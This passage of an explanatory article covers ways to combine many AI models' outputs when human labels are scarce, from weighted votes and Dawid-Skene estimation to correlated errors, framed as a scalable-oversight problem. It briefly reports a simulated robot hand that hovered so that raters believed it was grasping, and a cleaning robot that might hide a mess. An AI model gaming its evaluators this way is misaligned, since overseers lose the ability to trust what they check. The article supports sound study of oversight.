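# Combining the outputs of many AI models when human feedback is scarce

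## What does it mean to combine many models when human judgement is scarce?

Combining AI models means running several of them, or one of them several times, on the same task and turning the outputs into a single answer, score or decision. This takes few resources and often raises accuracy, because different runs make different mistakes. The hard part is deciding which outputs to believe when people can check only a small share of them. Work on that question draws on machine learning, the statistics of voting, and AI safety research on supervising systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for their supervisors to judge.

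Suppose five language models answer the same 1,000 hard questions, and an expert has time to check 50. On some questions all five models agree, on others they split three to two, and on a few every model gives a different answer. The five models are the *pool*, and the rule that combines their answers to each question into one is the *aggregator*. Each of the expert's judgements of an output is a *human label*, which everyone then treats as correct. The *label budget* is 50 labels.

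One could use that budget to grade all five models on the 50 questions, then choose the top scorer to answer the other 950. But a model that is right 70% of the time will usually score somewhere between 57% and 83% on a random 50, so the scores may well rank five models of similar ability in the wrong order. One could also leave the expert out and take a majority vote of the models. If each model is right 70% of the time on questions with two options, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. In practice their mistakes overlap, so voting helps less, and it is hard to tell how much less without labels.

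### Why labels run out

Generating model outputs costs a negligible amount compared with human annotation, as Ai, Pan and colleagues note in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025). For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had experienced professionals compare unlabelled deliverables from models and human experts on 220 tasks. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The design called for nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 per model, which is about a working year of expert time if each comparison was done separately. (Graders could rank several deliverables at once, so the real figure was probably lower.) Even then, two experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so treating human judgement as correct is a convention, and a generous one for work like this.

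In mathematics, human judgement is scarce because few people are qualified to give it. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. The company first thought its attempt at the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians (OpenAI, 2026, *Our First Proof submissions*). In October, it released results on 372 open problems in one day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a person only has to confirm that the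 formal statement is the intended one. That leaves more than 200 results for specialists to read. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

A larger budget would help with all of this by buying more hours from more experts, but it would help much less when the person judging cannot tell good work from bad. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour being evaluated as separate difficulties. In a well-known example of the second difficulty, which BlueDot uses in its course on AI alignment, a simulated robot hand was meant to learn to grasp a ball. It instead learned to hover in front of the ball, which looked like grasping to the people giving feedback.

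The problem is growing because each generation of models produces longer and more complicated outputs. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on safety questions, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was being deceptive. The most common answer among three unassisted raters was right on 62.5% of 3,957 items, compared with 65.3% for an AI model working alone. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes, so these figures do not measure human judgement in general. Still, more than a third of the labels collected this way for such tasks would be wrong.

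### Repeated runs, different models, interacting agents

The five models in the example are separate systems, but a pool can also consist of one model run many times. Language models pick each word partly at random, so forty runs on one question give forty pieces of reasoning and perhaps a dozen different answers. *Self-consistency* is a vote over such runs, and it needs no human labels. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompted a model to reason before answering, sampled 40 outputs, discarded the reasoning and kept the most frequent final answer. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, accuracy on a set of grade-school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

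Voting works because correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the right answer can win the vote even when a model is right only 30% of the time. If the other 70% of runs are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each gets only 7%. But if one wrong answer gets 40% of the runs, adding more runs makes the vote more likely to be wrong. So the guide's claim that accuracy improves steadily with the number of runs holds only where the model's most common answer is the right one. A vote also can't find an answer that no run contains. On one of the puzzles that Wang and colleagues tried, the smallest model scored 0% with both one run and forty.

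Using different models only partly reduces the risk that they will make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured how far errors coincide, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical error patterns). They found a score of 0.60 between a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model, and 0.41 between a human committee and either model. This suggests that a person's judgement adds something to the pool that another model's would not, even when the person is no more accurate.

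Methods for combining models also differ in when they act. The survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes methods that pick a suitable model before any text is written, methods that merge the models' predictions word by word during writing, and methods that work with complete answers. Methods in the third group require neither access to a model's internals nor a shared vocabulary. Most of what follows is about them.

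Agents (models that take actions with tools over many steps) form a different kind of pool when they read and respond to one another's work. In a small example from OpenAI's First Proof attempts, staff set up a back-and-forth between the internal model and ChatGPT to verify and format the proofs. Interaction can let one model catch another's mistake, but it can also spread the mistake, in which case agreement among five agents may be no stronger evidence than one agent's opinion.

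### What gets combined, and by what rule

If the 1,000 questions are multiple-choice, the simplest aggregator is a *majority vote*: choose the option that the most models gave. (Strictly this is a plurality, since with four options the winner may have fewer than half the votes.) For answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ the output is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if model $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The rule gives the weakest model as much say as the strongest, and it takes no account of two models that always err together.

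Scores are no harder to combine. If five models each rate an essay from 1 to 10, one can average the ratings or take the median, though ratings from a harsh grader and a lenient one may need adjusting first. Free text is harder because two essays, proofs or programs are rarely identical, so one can't count how many models gave the same answer. Wang and colleagues noted this limit for self-consistency, which needs a fixed set of possible answers or some way to tell whether two texts agree. When the outputs are actions, such as five different changes that agents propose to a company's database, someone also has to choose among them before any of them runs.

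For text and actions, the usual approach is to select one output. *Best-of-N* means producing N outputs and keeping the one with the highest score from a judge or verifier. A *judge* is any person or model that scores or compares outputs. A *verifier* only estimates how likely an output is to be correct; it may be a trained model or a program such as the Lean checker, which returns yes or no. Patwardhan and colleagues used best-of-four with GPT-5 as the judge to try to improve GPT-5's own deliverables. Majority voting is also a kind of best-of-N, in which an answer's score is the number of other runs that agree with it. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents self-consistency this way, as the alternative to choosing with a learned verifier.

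One reason to train a verifier, even though measuring agreement needs no labels, is that models have been poor at judging their own work. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each solution by the probability the model assigned to it, and got 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote. The model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions. Training a verifier to tell them apart took labelled examples, which again requires expert judgement.

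### Where a human label can enter

The expert's 50 checks could be used to set the weights in a vote, so that more accurate models count for more. Ai and colleagues show that if each model's accuracy is known and the models err independently, the best possible aggregator is a weighted vote. Because measuring accuracy takes labels, much of their work goes into estimating it from how the models agree with each other instead. The expert could also use the checks to choose one of the five models, or one of several aggregators. For both uses, how much the checks reveal depends heavily on the form of the output. On a multiple-choice question, the expert can grade all five models by finding the right option once, so 50 checks yield 250 verdicts. If the models write essays and the expert reads one per check, 50 checks cover 1% of the 5,000 outputs.

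Another use is to save the expert for doubtful cases and let the pool decide the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by AI. They ran a fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence to judge whether it was accurate, took the majority verdict, and measured confidence by the share of runs that agreed with it. For the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, they used the majority verdict of human raters instead. On those sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more sentences judged correctly. At the same rate, the running example would send about 146 questions to an expert who has time for 50.

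That gain is probably somewhat overstated, since the researchers picked the 62% threshold from among those that did best on the same 1,918 sentences. Shi and colleagues ran a stricter test across eight datasets, fitting thresholds on one set of items and applying them to others. A perfect dispatcher, which always chose the right source when either the human committee or the model had the answer, would have reached 78.0%. Yet across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human help, the best-performing dispatching rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points *below* the better source alone. Sending doubtful cases to people seems to work when the model's confidence is a good guide to its errors and people do better on those cases, but neither condition is safe to assume.

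Labels can also be used in training, where they have the widest influence. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a *reward model* learns from the comparisons to predict which output people would prefer. A language model then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The original comparisons, including the mistakes in them, therefore affect a far larger set of outputs that no person has seen.

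### Where the problem comes from

In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate individual doctors' error rates from their disagreements about the same patients, with no record of who had been right. Researchers took up the method again in the 2000s, when online marketplaces let them buy many cheap, unreliable labels for every image or sentence. Machine learning researchers also developed ways to combine predictors, called "ensembles", but these used a labelled training set. Leo Breiman's bagging (1996) trained many copies of a predictor on random resamples of one dataset and combined their predictions by vote, and boosting trained each new predictor to concentrate on examples that the earlier ones had got wrong. A pool of language models answering 1,000 new questions is closer to Dawid and Skene's doctors, because there are no known correct answers to learn from.

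The concern about scarce supervision comes from AI safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named the problem *scalable oversight* ("scalable supervision" in the abstract). Its example is an office-cleaning robot. The designers want to train it on something like the verdict of a user who has spent a few hours inspecting the result, but nobody can do that for every training example, so training relies on substitutes that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on visible dirt may learn to cover the mess. The researchers treated this as a learning problem in which the agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts but is judged on all of them, and they suggested starting with experiments that reveal the reward on a random 10%. They hoped to combine a few evaluations of the true objective with frequent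 use of an imperfect proxy. In the five-model case, the expert's 50 checks are the evaluations of the true objective, and the pool's votes and scores are the proxy.

The term's meaning has since drifted. BlueDot notes that the field has no clear consensus on what the term covers, and Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also refer to the number of outputs. Recent theory emphasizes difficulty. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes a setting in which people's true preferences are a function that is hard for them to compute but easy for an AI, and criticizes most work in this line for assuming that the AI has already learned the right function.

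The two senses of scarcity differ in whether more time would help the expert with 50 checks. If the expert could settle all 1,000 questions given a free year, the 50 labels are sound and the problem is how to use them to answer the remaining questions. If some questions are too hard for the expert no matter how much time they have, some of the 50 labels are probably wrong too. This case calls for a different kind of help, such as debate, in which models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge.

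## How should the models' votes be weighted?

The simplest way to combine the models' outputs is to give each model one vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority vote does better than a single voter, a result now called the *Condorcet jury theorem*. Suppose a question has two options, and each voter independently picks the right one with probability $p$. If $p$ is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If $p$ is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, so a single voter does best. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority's accuracy rises from 78% with three voters to 92% with 11 and 97% with 21. When each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time with five voters and only 17% with 21.

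To see why, suppose two voters join an odd-numbered group. They can change the result only if one side leads by a single vote and both of them vote against it. When the lead is a single vote, all the other votes cancel out, so the result is right with probability $p$, the same as for one voter. In that case, the two new voters turn a wrong result into a right one with probability $(1-p)p^2$, and a right result into a wrong one with probability $p(1-p)^2$. The first probability is larger, and adding the voters therefore helps, exactly when $p$ is above one half.

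The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes both of Condorcet's conclusions (that larger groups do better, and that huge ones are almost infallible) as controversial, and under some later theorems a small group can be best. A pool of language models breaks Condorcet's assumptions because the models differ in accuracy and share mistakes. Weighting the votes addresses the differences in accuracy, but most of the theory behind the weights still assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one model's error gives no information about another's. Real models violate this assumption, so the formulas describe a best case.

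### Weights from known accuracies

Suppose options A and B are equally likely, and model $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ whichever is true. A vote for A from that model is $p_i/(1-p_i)$ times as likely if A is right as it is if B is right, so it multiplies the odds in favour of A by that factor. A vote for B divides them by the same factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each model's vote gets the *log-odds weight*

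$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The aggregator adds up the weights behind each option and picks the larger total. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that no other rule does better for independent voters of known accuracy, according to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013). An accuracy of 50% gives a weight of 0, 60% gives 0.41, 70% gives 0.85, 80% gives 1.39 and 90% gives 2.20. Below 50% the weight is negative, so a vote for A counts as evidence for B.

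In a pool of four models with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the best model has a weight of 2.20 and the other three have a combined weight of 1.22. The weighted vote follows the best model even when all three others disagree with it, so the pool is right 90% of the time and the weaker models have no effect. A majority vote with ties broken at random would be right only 76% of the time.

Suppose four models have accuracies of 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. The best model's vote has a weight of 1.39 and the other three have a combined weight of 2.54, so they overrule it only when all three agree on a different answer. The weighted vote is right 84.7% of the time, compared with 80% for the best model alone and about 82% for a majority vote. A single model would need an accuracy of about 93% to overrule three 70% models that all agree.

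Ai and colleagues prove more generally that the optimal weighted vote is strictly better than any single model unless one model's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined. This exception always applies when there are two models of different accuracy, both above 50%. The log-odds rule then always gives the more accurate model's answer, as *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out, so combining two models this way does not improve accuracy.

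Questions with more than two options favour the group. If there are $K$ options and a model's wrong answers are spread evenly over the $K-1$ wrong ones, each particular wrong answer has probability $(1-p_i)/(K-1)$. The same derivation then gives

$$w_i = \log\frac{(K-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Ai and colleagues call the resulting vote Optimal Weight. With four options, the 0.9 model has a weight of 3.30 and each 0.6 model has 1.50. Three 0.6 models that agree now have a combined weight of 4.51 and outvote the best model, because models making independent mistakes would rarely choose the same wrong option. The weight reaches zero at 25% accuracy, the rate for random guessing, so a model that is right 40% of the time still gets a positive weight.

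Their simulation of four independent models, with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, shows the size of this effect. With two options, majority vote was right 85.1% of the time, the best model 90.3% and the optimally weighted vote 91.4%. With four options, majority vote rose to 92.6% and overtook the best model, while the weighted vote reached 94.9%. With ten options, majority vote and the weighted vote were within 1.3 percentage points of each other.

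Ai and colleagues shuffle the order of the options on every question to spread a model's errors evenly across the answer letters. Several models can still choose the same tempting wrong answer, because shuffling only changes its letter. Ai and colleagues also allow for some questions being harder than others for every model. The best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights based on an ability score for each model, as long as the models' errors are independent within each question. When all the models are equally accurate, the weights are equal and majority vote is optimal. This includes repeated runs of one model, provided the runs err independently.

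In practice, the models' accuracies have to be estimated. With only 50 labels, the estimated weight of a 70% model on two-option questions could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.6, when the correct value is 0.85. A model that gets 10 out of 10 right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight, so it would outvote any number of others. Capping the estimate, say at 98%, prevents infinite weights but doesn't make the estimates less noisy.

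### Working out accuracy from agreement

Accurate models agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do, so the pattern of agreement contains information about accuracy even when nobody has labelled anything. For two options there is an exact formula. Write each answer $a_i$ as $+1$ or $-1$, and the unknown true answer as $Y$, also $+1$ or $-1$. The product $a_iY$ is $+1$ when model $i$ is right and $-1$ when it is wrong, so its average is $2p_i-1$. Since $Y^2=1$, the product of two models' answers equals $(a_1Y)(a_2Y)$. If the models err independently, its average is

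$$\mathbb{E}[a_1a_2] = (2p_1-1)(2p_2-1).$$

Anyone who has the models' answers can compute the left side. Two models give one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough, but three models give three equations with three unknowns. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) solves these equations directly and calls this the *triplet method*. The paper uses it on training data labelled by crude rules, such as one that finds TV interviews with Bernie Sanders by searching the captions for his name.

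Suppose the three accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so that $2p-1$ is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The average products are 0.48 for the first and second models, 0.32 for the first and third, and 0.24 for the second and third. Someone who sees only these averages can compute

$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64,$$

which gives $2p_1-1=0.8$ and an accuracy of 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 then gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two.

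But 0.64 has two square roots. Taking $-0.8$ instead gives $-0.8$, $-0.6$ and $-0.4$, or accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The products are the same, because three models that are usually wrong agree just as often as three that are usually right. Unlabelled data can't distinguish these cases on two-option questions, so we have to assume something about the models. *Embroid* (2023), a method for improving language models' classifications, assumes that every source beats chance. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) assumes only that most of them do. A handful of human labels would also settle it, since a model that is right 90% of the time is easy to tell from one that is right 10% of the time.

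With five models, each belongs to six triplets, and Fu and colleagues take the mean or median of the six estimates. With only the three models above, 1,000 unlabelled questions would be enough to estimate each model's accuracy with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Grading the models on 50 labelled questions would give standard errors of 4 to 6.5 points. So if the errors really are independent, agreement on unlabelled questions gives more precise estimates than all the labels the expert can provide.

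That condition matters because the method treats all agreement as a sign of accuracy. If the second and third models shared enough mistakes to raise their average product from 0.24 to 0.50, the same equations would give estimated accuracies of 78%, 93% and 79%, ranking the best model last.

Another complication arises when one answer is much more common than the other. Two models that answer "yes" to everything agree all the time and are useless. Parisi and colleagues deal with this by subtracting each model's average answer before multiplying, which gives the covariance. For two independent models it equals

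$$(2\pi_i-1)(2\pi_j-1)(1-b^2),$$

where $b$ is the share of questions whose true answer is yes minus the share whose true answer is no, and $\pi$ is *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on the two kinds of question. A model that always says yes has zero covariance with every other model, and a balanced accuracy of 50%. The factor $1-b^2$ is unknown, but it is the same for every pair, so the covariances still rank the models.

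For a large pool, Parisi and colleagues fit one number per model so that the products of each pair of numbers match the whole table of covariances as closely as possible (they take the table's leading eigenvector after adjusting its diagonal). They use these numbers as weights. The result is close to the log-odds rule when the models are not far above chance, and it resists a small group of colluding classifiers better than majority vote does. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) applies an improved version to data from particle colliders.

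### Estimating answers and accuracies together

Dawid and Skene's method rests on the same independence assumption but works by repeated guessing. If we knew the true answers, we could easily compute each model's accuracy, and if we knew the accuracies, we could easily compute the most likely answers. We know neither, so the procedure alternates between them:

1. Guess the true answers, usually by majority vote.
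2. Treat the guesses as correct and compute how often each model gives each answer for each true answer. This table is the model's *confusion matrix*. Also compute how common each true answer is.
3. Use these figures to compute, for every question, the probability that each option is the true answer.
4. Repeat step 2 with these probabilities in place of the first guesses, then step 3, and so on until the numbers stop changing.

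This is an instance of *expectation-maximisation* (EM), in which step 3 is the expectation step and step 2 the maximisation step. For a question $q$ on which model $m$ gave answer $a_m$, step 3 computes

$$P(\text{true answer} = k) \;\propto\; \rho_k \prod_m C^{(m)}_{k,\,a_m},$$

where $\rho_k$ is how common answer $k$ is and $C^{(m)}_{k,a}$ is the probability that model $m$ answers $a$ when the truth is $k$.

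Over a very large set of two-option questions, for example, the three models with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% would agree with the majority vote 89%, 85% and 77% of the time. These are the first estimates of their accuracies, and they are too high for the two weaker models because each model's own vote helps decide the majority. In the next step, the estimated probability that the majority is right is 93% when the third model disagrees with the other two, but only 70% when the first model disagrees. Recomputing the accuracies with these probabilities gives 88%, 82% and 72%, and further rounds settle at 90%, 80% and 70%.

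Full confusion matrices can capture a model that often mistakes B for C but never C for B. With four options, they require estimating 12 numbers per model, compared with one for a single accuracy. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when at least three raters of varying reliability agree only modestly. Two raters provide too few equations to determine the matrices, so extra information is needed. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which used two language models to label code comments, started the procedure from 400 human labels and assumed that each model is usually right.

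Each round of EM improves the fit to the observed answers, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall. Parisi and colleagues warn that starting from majority vote can cause this, and they get better results by starting from their covariance weights. EM can also reach the reversed solution, in which every good model looks bad. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), a study of language models as judges, handles this by choosing the orientation that agrees with the majority vote, which works only if the majority is usually right. According to *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which reviews these methods, language models violate the independence assumption because they share training data. The paper also reports that even a small number of true labels substantially improves the estimates.

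### A test on nine small models

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these methods can replace labels for language models. The study used nine models with up to 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and 1,560 questions: 240 from exams in six subjects, 120 grade-school maths problems, 600 science questions, and 600 that ask for the most plausible continuation of a passage. The models' accuracies ranged from 24%, roughly the rate for random guessing on the multiple-choice questions, to 75%.

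Their "jury" is a simplified Dawid-Skene model. It gives each AI model a single reliability instead of a confusion matrix, and treats that model's errors as spread evenly over the other answers the pool gave. The researchers used EM to estimate the reliabilities from unlabelled answers to half the questions, converted them into log-odds weights for voting on the other half, and averaged the results over ten such splits. For comparison, they also computed the weights from the models' graded answers to the first half, which took 780 labels.

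Each model's vote also took one of three forms. The simplest was a single answer. The next was the most common of eight sampled answers. The richest was the full distribution of those eight answers, so a model that answered B five times and C three times gave five eighths of its weight to B and three eighths to C.

| What each model contributes | Equal weights | Weights from 780 labels | Weights from agreement |
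|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Most common of eight answers | 63.1% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| Distribution of eight answers | 71.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% |

The plain majority vote in the top left corner did 12 points worse than the best single model, because several of the nine models were barely better than guessing but counted as much as the best. Keeping the distributions added 8.4 points, and weighting the models by agreement added another 5.5. (If the weighting is done first, it adds 9.3 points and the distributions add 4.6.) Extra samples alone barely changed the equal vote, as the middle row shows, so the gain came from keeping the information about how divided each model was. On multiple-choice questions this takes almost no extra computation, since a single run of the model already produces a probability for every option. But where models report their own confidence,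 an overconfident one can dominate the total unless someone recalibrates it first, as *IFRS Compliance Verification* points out.

Using the 780 labels to weight the models did not measurably improve accuracy. The jury was 0.6 points ahead of the label-based weights, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +2.0 after Rozza and colleagues accounted for chance variation from refitting both methods. That interval is too wide to show that the two methods are equally good. The label-based weights were slightly but not significantly ahead with single answers, and ahead by 0.9 points on average with only three models in the pool. The result applies only to using labels to estimate a single accuracy per model, and the same 780 labels might be more useful for another purpose.

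The jury scored 76.9%, 2.0 points above the best single model, or 1.6 points above it when that model also voted over eight samples on the maths problems. Most of the gain came from maths, where the jury was right on 80% of problems and the best model overall on 60%, partly because the pool included a model that was good at maths and poor at everything else. On the 1,200 science and continuation questions, the jury and the best model were within 0.2 points of each other. Combining helped where the best model overall was not the strongest, and elsewhere it didn't help but did little harm. Matching the best model is still useful when there are no labels to show which model that is.

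Rozza and colleagues also studied the risk of a reversed solution. In theory, it should not arise on questions with three or more options. Wrong models scatter over several answers, so the rate at which three models all agree shows whether they are mostly right or mostly wrong. The researchers prove that this determines every model's reliability if at least three models differ from chance. EM can still find the reversed solution. When each model gave one answer, starting EM from a reliability of 0.3 instead of 0.6 led on every split to weights that chose the right answer only about 9% of the time. This solution fitted the unlabelled answers better than the good one did, so picking the solution with the best fit would have picked the wrong one.

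Small pools were especially prone to collapse. When EM counted each model's eight samples as one vote, 58 of the 84 possible three-model pools collapsed, with an average accuracy of 15.8%. When it counted them as eight votes, no pool collapsed from the standard starting point. Comparing a pool's answers with the most common answers can reveal a collapse without labels. On one split, the collapsed pools agreed with the most common answer on 17% of questions, compared with 67% for the others. Flagging pools with less than 40% agreement caught 54 of the 58 collapses and raised 2 false alarms.

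The jury's probabilities are much less trustworthy than its answers. On average it gave its chosen answer a probability of 99.1%, but it was right 76.9% of the time. Sending its doubtful answers to an expert would first require recalibrating these probabilities, which takes some labels.

### Surprisingly popular answers

Weighting by agreement rewards models that side with the rest of the pool. Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) proposed an almost opposite rule for human crowds, which picks the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted, even if it is in the minority. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, so the rule picks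 it.

Ai and colleagues estimate such predictions from how often the models' answers coincide, so nobody has to ask the models for them. If one model answers A on 80% of the questions where another answers A, then an A from the second predicts an A from the first with 80% probability. Averaging these predictions over the pool gives an expected number of votes for each option, and the rule picks the option whose actual votes exceed that number by the most.

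The paper's worked example shows why the surprisingly popular rule goes wrong for independent models. Two of four models are always right, and the other two guess at random between two options. Both guessers are wrong a quarter of the time, which splits the vote two against two. Majority vote breaks this tie at random, so it is right 7/8 of the time overall. The surprisingly popular rule instead compares each option's votes with the number expected. Each perfect model always agrees with the other one and agrees with each guesser half the time, so its predicted probability of voting for the right answer is $(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12)/3=\tfrac23$. For each guesser, the probability is $\tfrac12$. The right answer is therefore expected to get 2.33 votes and the wrong one 1.67. In a tie, each gets 2 votes, so the rule picks the wrong answer because it got more votes than expected.

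The rule fails because it discounts agreement between models that usually agree, even when they agree because they are both right. Ai and colleagues therefore proposed *inverse surprising popularity*, which instead computes what each model's answer would have predicted if it had been different. In the example, each perfect model's predicted probability of voting for the right answer becomes $(0+\tfrac12+\tfrac12)/3=\tfrac13$, the expected votes for that answer fall to 1.67, and the right answer wins every time.

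If the models are independent and each is at least as good as chance, the right answer's average lead is provably largest with the inverse rule, smaller with majority vote and smallest with the original rule. A larger average lead usually means more correct decisions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The proposed explanation is that the original rule corrects for biases that a crowd shares, and capable language models have less of this bias to correct. That explanation is open to doubt, because two copies of one mediocre model agree exactly as often as two perfect models, and the inverse rule would treat both pairs the same way. Which rule works better depends on whether models agree because they are accurate or because they make the same mistakes.

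Ai and colleagues tested the rules on three tasks: comparing two chatbot answers (UltraFeedback, 56,380 comparisons), answering four-option exam questions (MMLU, 109,820 questions), and predicting whether a woman in an Indian maternal health programme would listen to her next phone message (ARMMAN, 11,785 predictions). They also used agreement between models to estimate the accuracies for the Optimal Weight formula, fitting them to how often each pair of models gives each pair of answers. The results below use the strongest model from each of four families.

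| Rule | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Surprisingly popular | 72.3% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Inverse surprising popularity | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Optimal Weight, accuracies from agreement | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model (needs labels to identify) | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

The experiment used 16 pools of models for each task, made by swapping in weaker models. The inverse rule beat majority vote in 46 of the 48 cases, and the weighted vote did so in 47. The original rule lost to majority vote in all 16 MMLU pools and in 12 of the ARMMAN pools, as the theory predicts. But on UltraFeedback it beat majority vote in 15 of 16 pools, and it was within about 0.1 points of the inverse rule in 15. The theory explains neither result. Models may well share more biases about which of two chatbot answers is better than about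 exam questions, but the experiment didn't test that. So the finding that surprisingly popular voting does not help language models holds for questions with factual answers, but looks doubtful for judgements of quality.

Rozza and colleagues ran several of these rules on their nine small models, using single answers. Over all 1,560 questions, the inverse rule got 69.1%, compared with 63.0% for majority vote and 72.3% for their jury. On the multiple-choice questions, Optimal Weight with accuracies estimated from agreement got 71.3%, and a variant that treats the inverse rule's answers as labels got 71.6%. The jury's 72.4% was not significantly better than either. Both versions of Optimal Weight ranked the models almost perfectly but overestimated every model's accuracy, by an average of 14 and 10 points respectively. Overlapping mistakes would produce this pattern, because neither version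 can distinguish agreement on a wrong answer from agreement on a right one.

The largest gains over majority vote came from pools in which one model seems to have had enough weight to determine every answer. On ARMMAN, Optimal Weight scored 84.30% in all four pools that contained both GPT-3.5 and the larger Phi-4 model, regardless of which Qwen and Llama models were also included. The identical scores suggest that it followed Phi-4 every time, much as the 0.9 model determines every answer in a pool with three 0.6 models. One of these pools produced the biggest improvement in the whole study, from 70.1% to 84.3%. The method was useful because it found a good model without labels, but the gain comes from selecting one model, not from combining several.

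With optimal weights, adding a model to the pool should never lower accuracy, because the new model's weight can be set to zero. With estimated weights, accuracy did fall when Ai and colleagues went from the four strong models to all eight. Their best label-free weighted vote dropped from 73.7% to 72.4% on UltraFeedback, from 90.4% to 88.6% on MMLU and from 85.8% to 85.1% on ARMMAN. The added models were weaker and came from the same four families as the strong ones, and the estimated weights did not discount them enough.

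## Why do many models count for so few independent votes?

The rules for weighting votes work best when models err independently, but real models often get the same questions wrong. Their errors are *correlated*, meaning that several models fail on the same items more often than chance would produce. Suppose two models are each wrong on 30% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9% of questions. With error rates $q_1$ and $q_2$ and a correlation $r$ between their errors, the share is

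$$P(\text{both wrong}) = q_1q_2 + r\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)}.$$

The correlation is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when two models fail on exactly the same questions. At $r=0.391$, the two models in the example would both be wrong on the same 17% of questions, almost twice as many as if their errors were independent.

### Counting independent votes

To see what correlation does to a pool of $k$ models, give each model a score of 1 on questions it gets wrong and 0 on the rest, then rescale the scores so that each model's variance is 1. The average of the $k$ scores has variance

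$$\frac{1}{k^2}\big[k + k(k-1)r\big] = \frac{1+(k-1)r}{k},$$

because it combines $k$ variances of 1 with $k(k-1)$ covariances that average $r$. An average of $n$ independent scores would have variance $1/n$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

The statistician Leslie Kish published this kind of correction in 1965 for surveys, where people sampled from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers.

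For nine models with $r=0.391$, the formula gives $9/4.128 = 2.18$ votes. With 32 models it gives 2.44. As $k$ grows, the result approaches $1/r$, which is 2.56 here, so adding more models with the same average correlation would never give three independent votes. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the limit is ten votes.

### Nine judges on four tests

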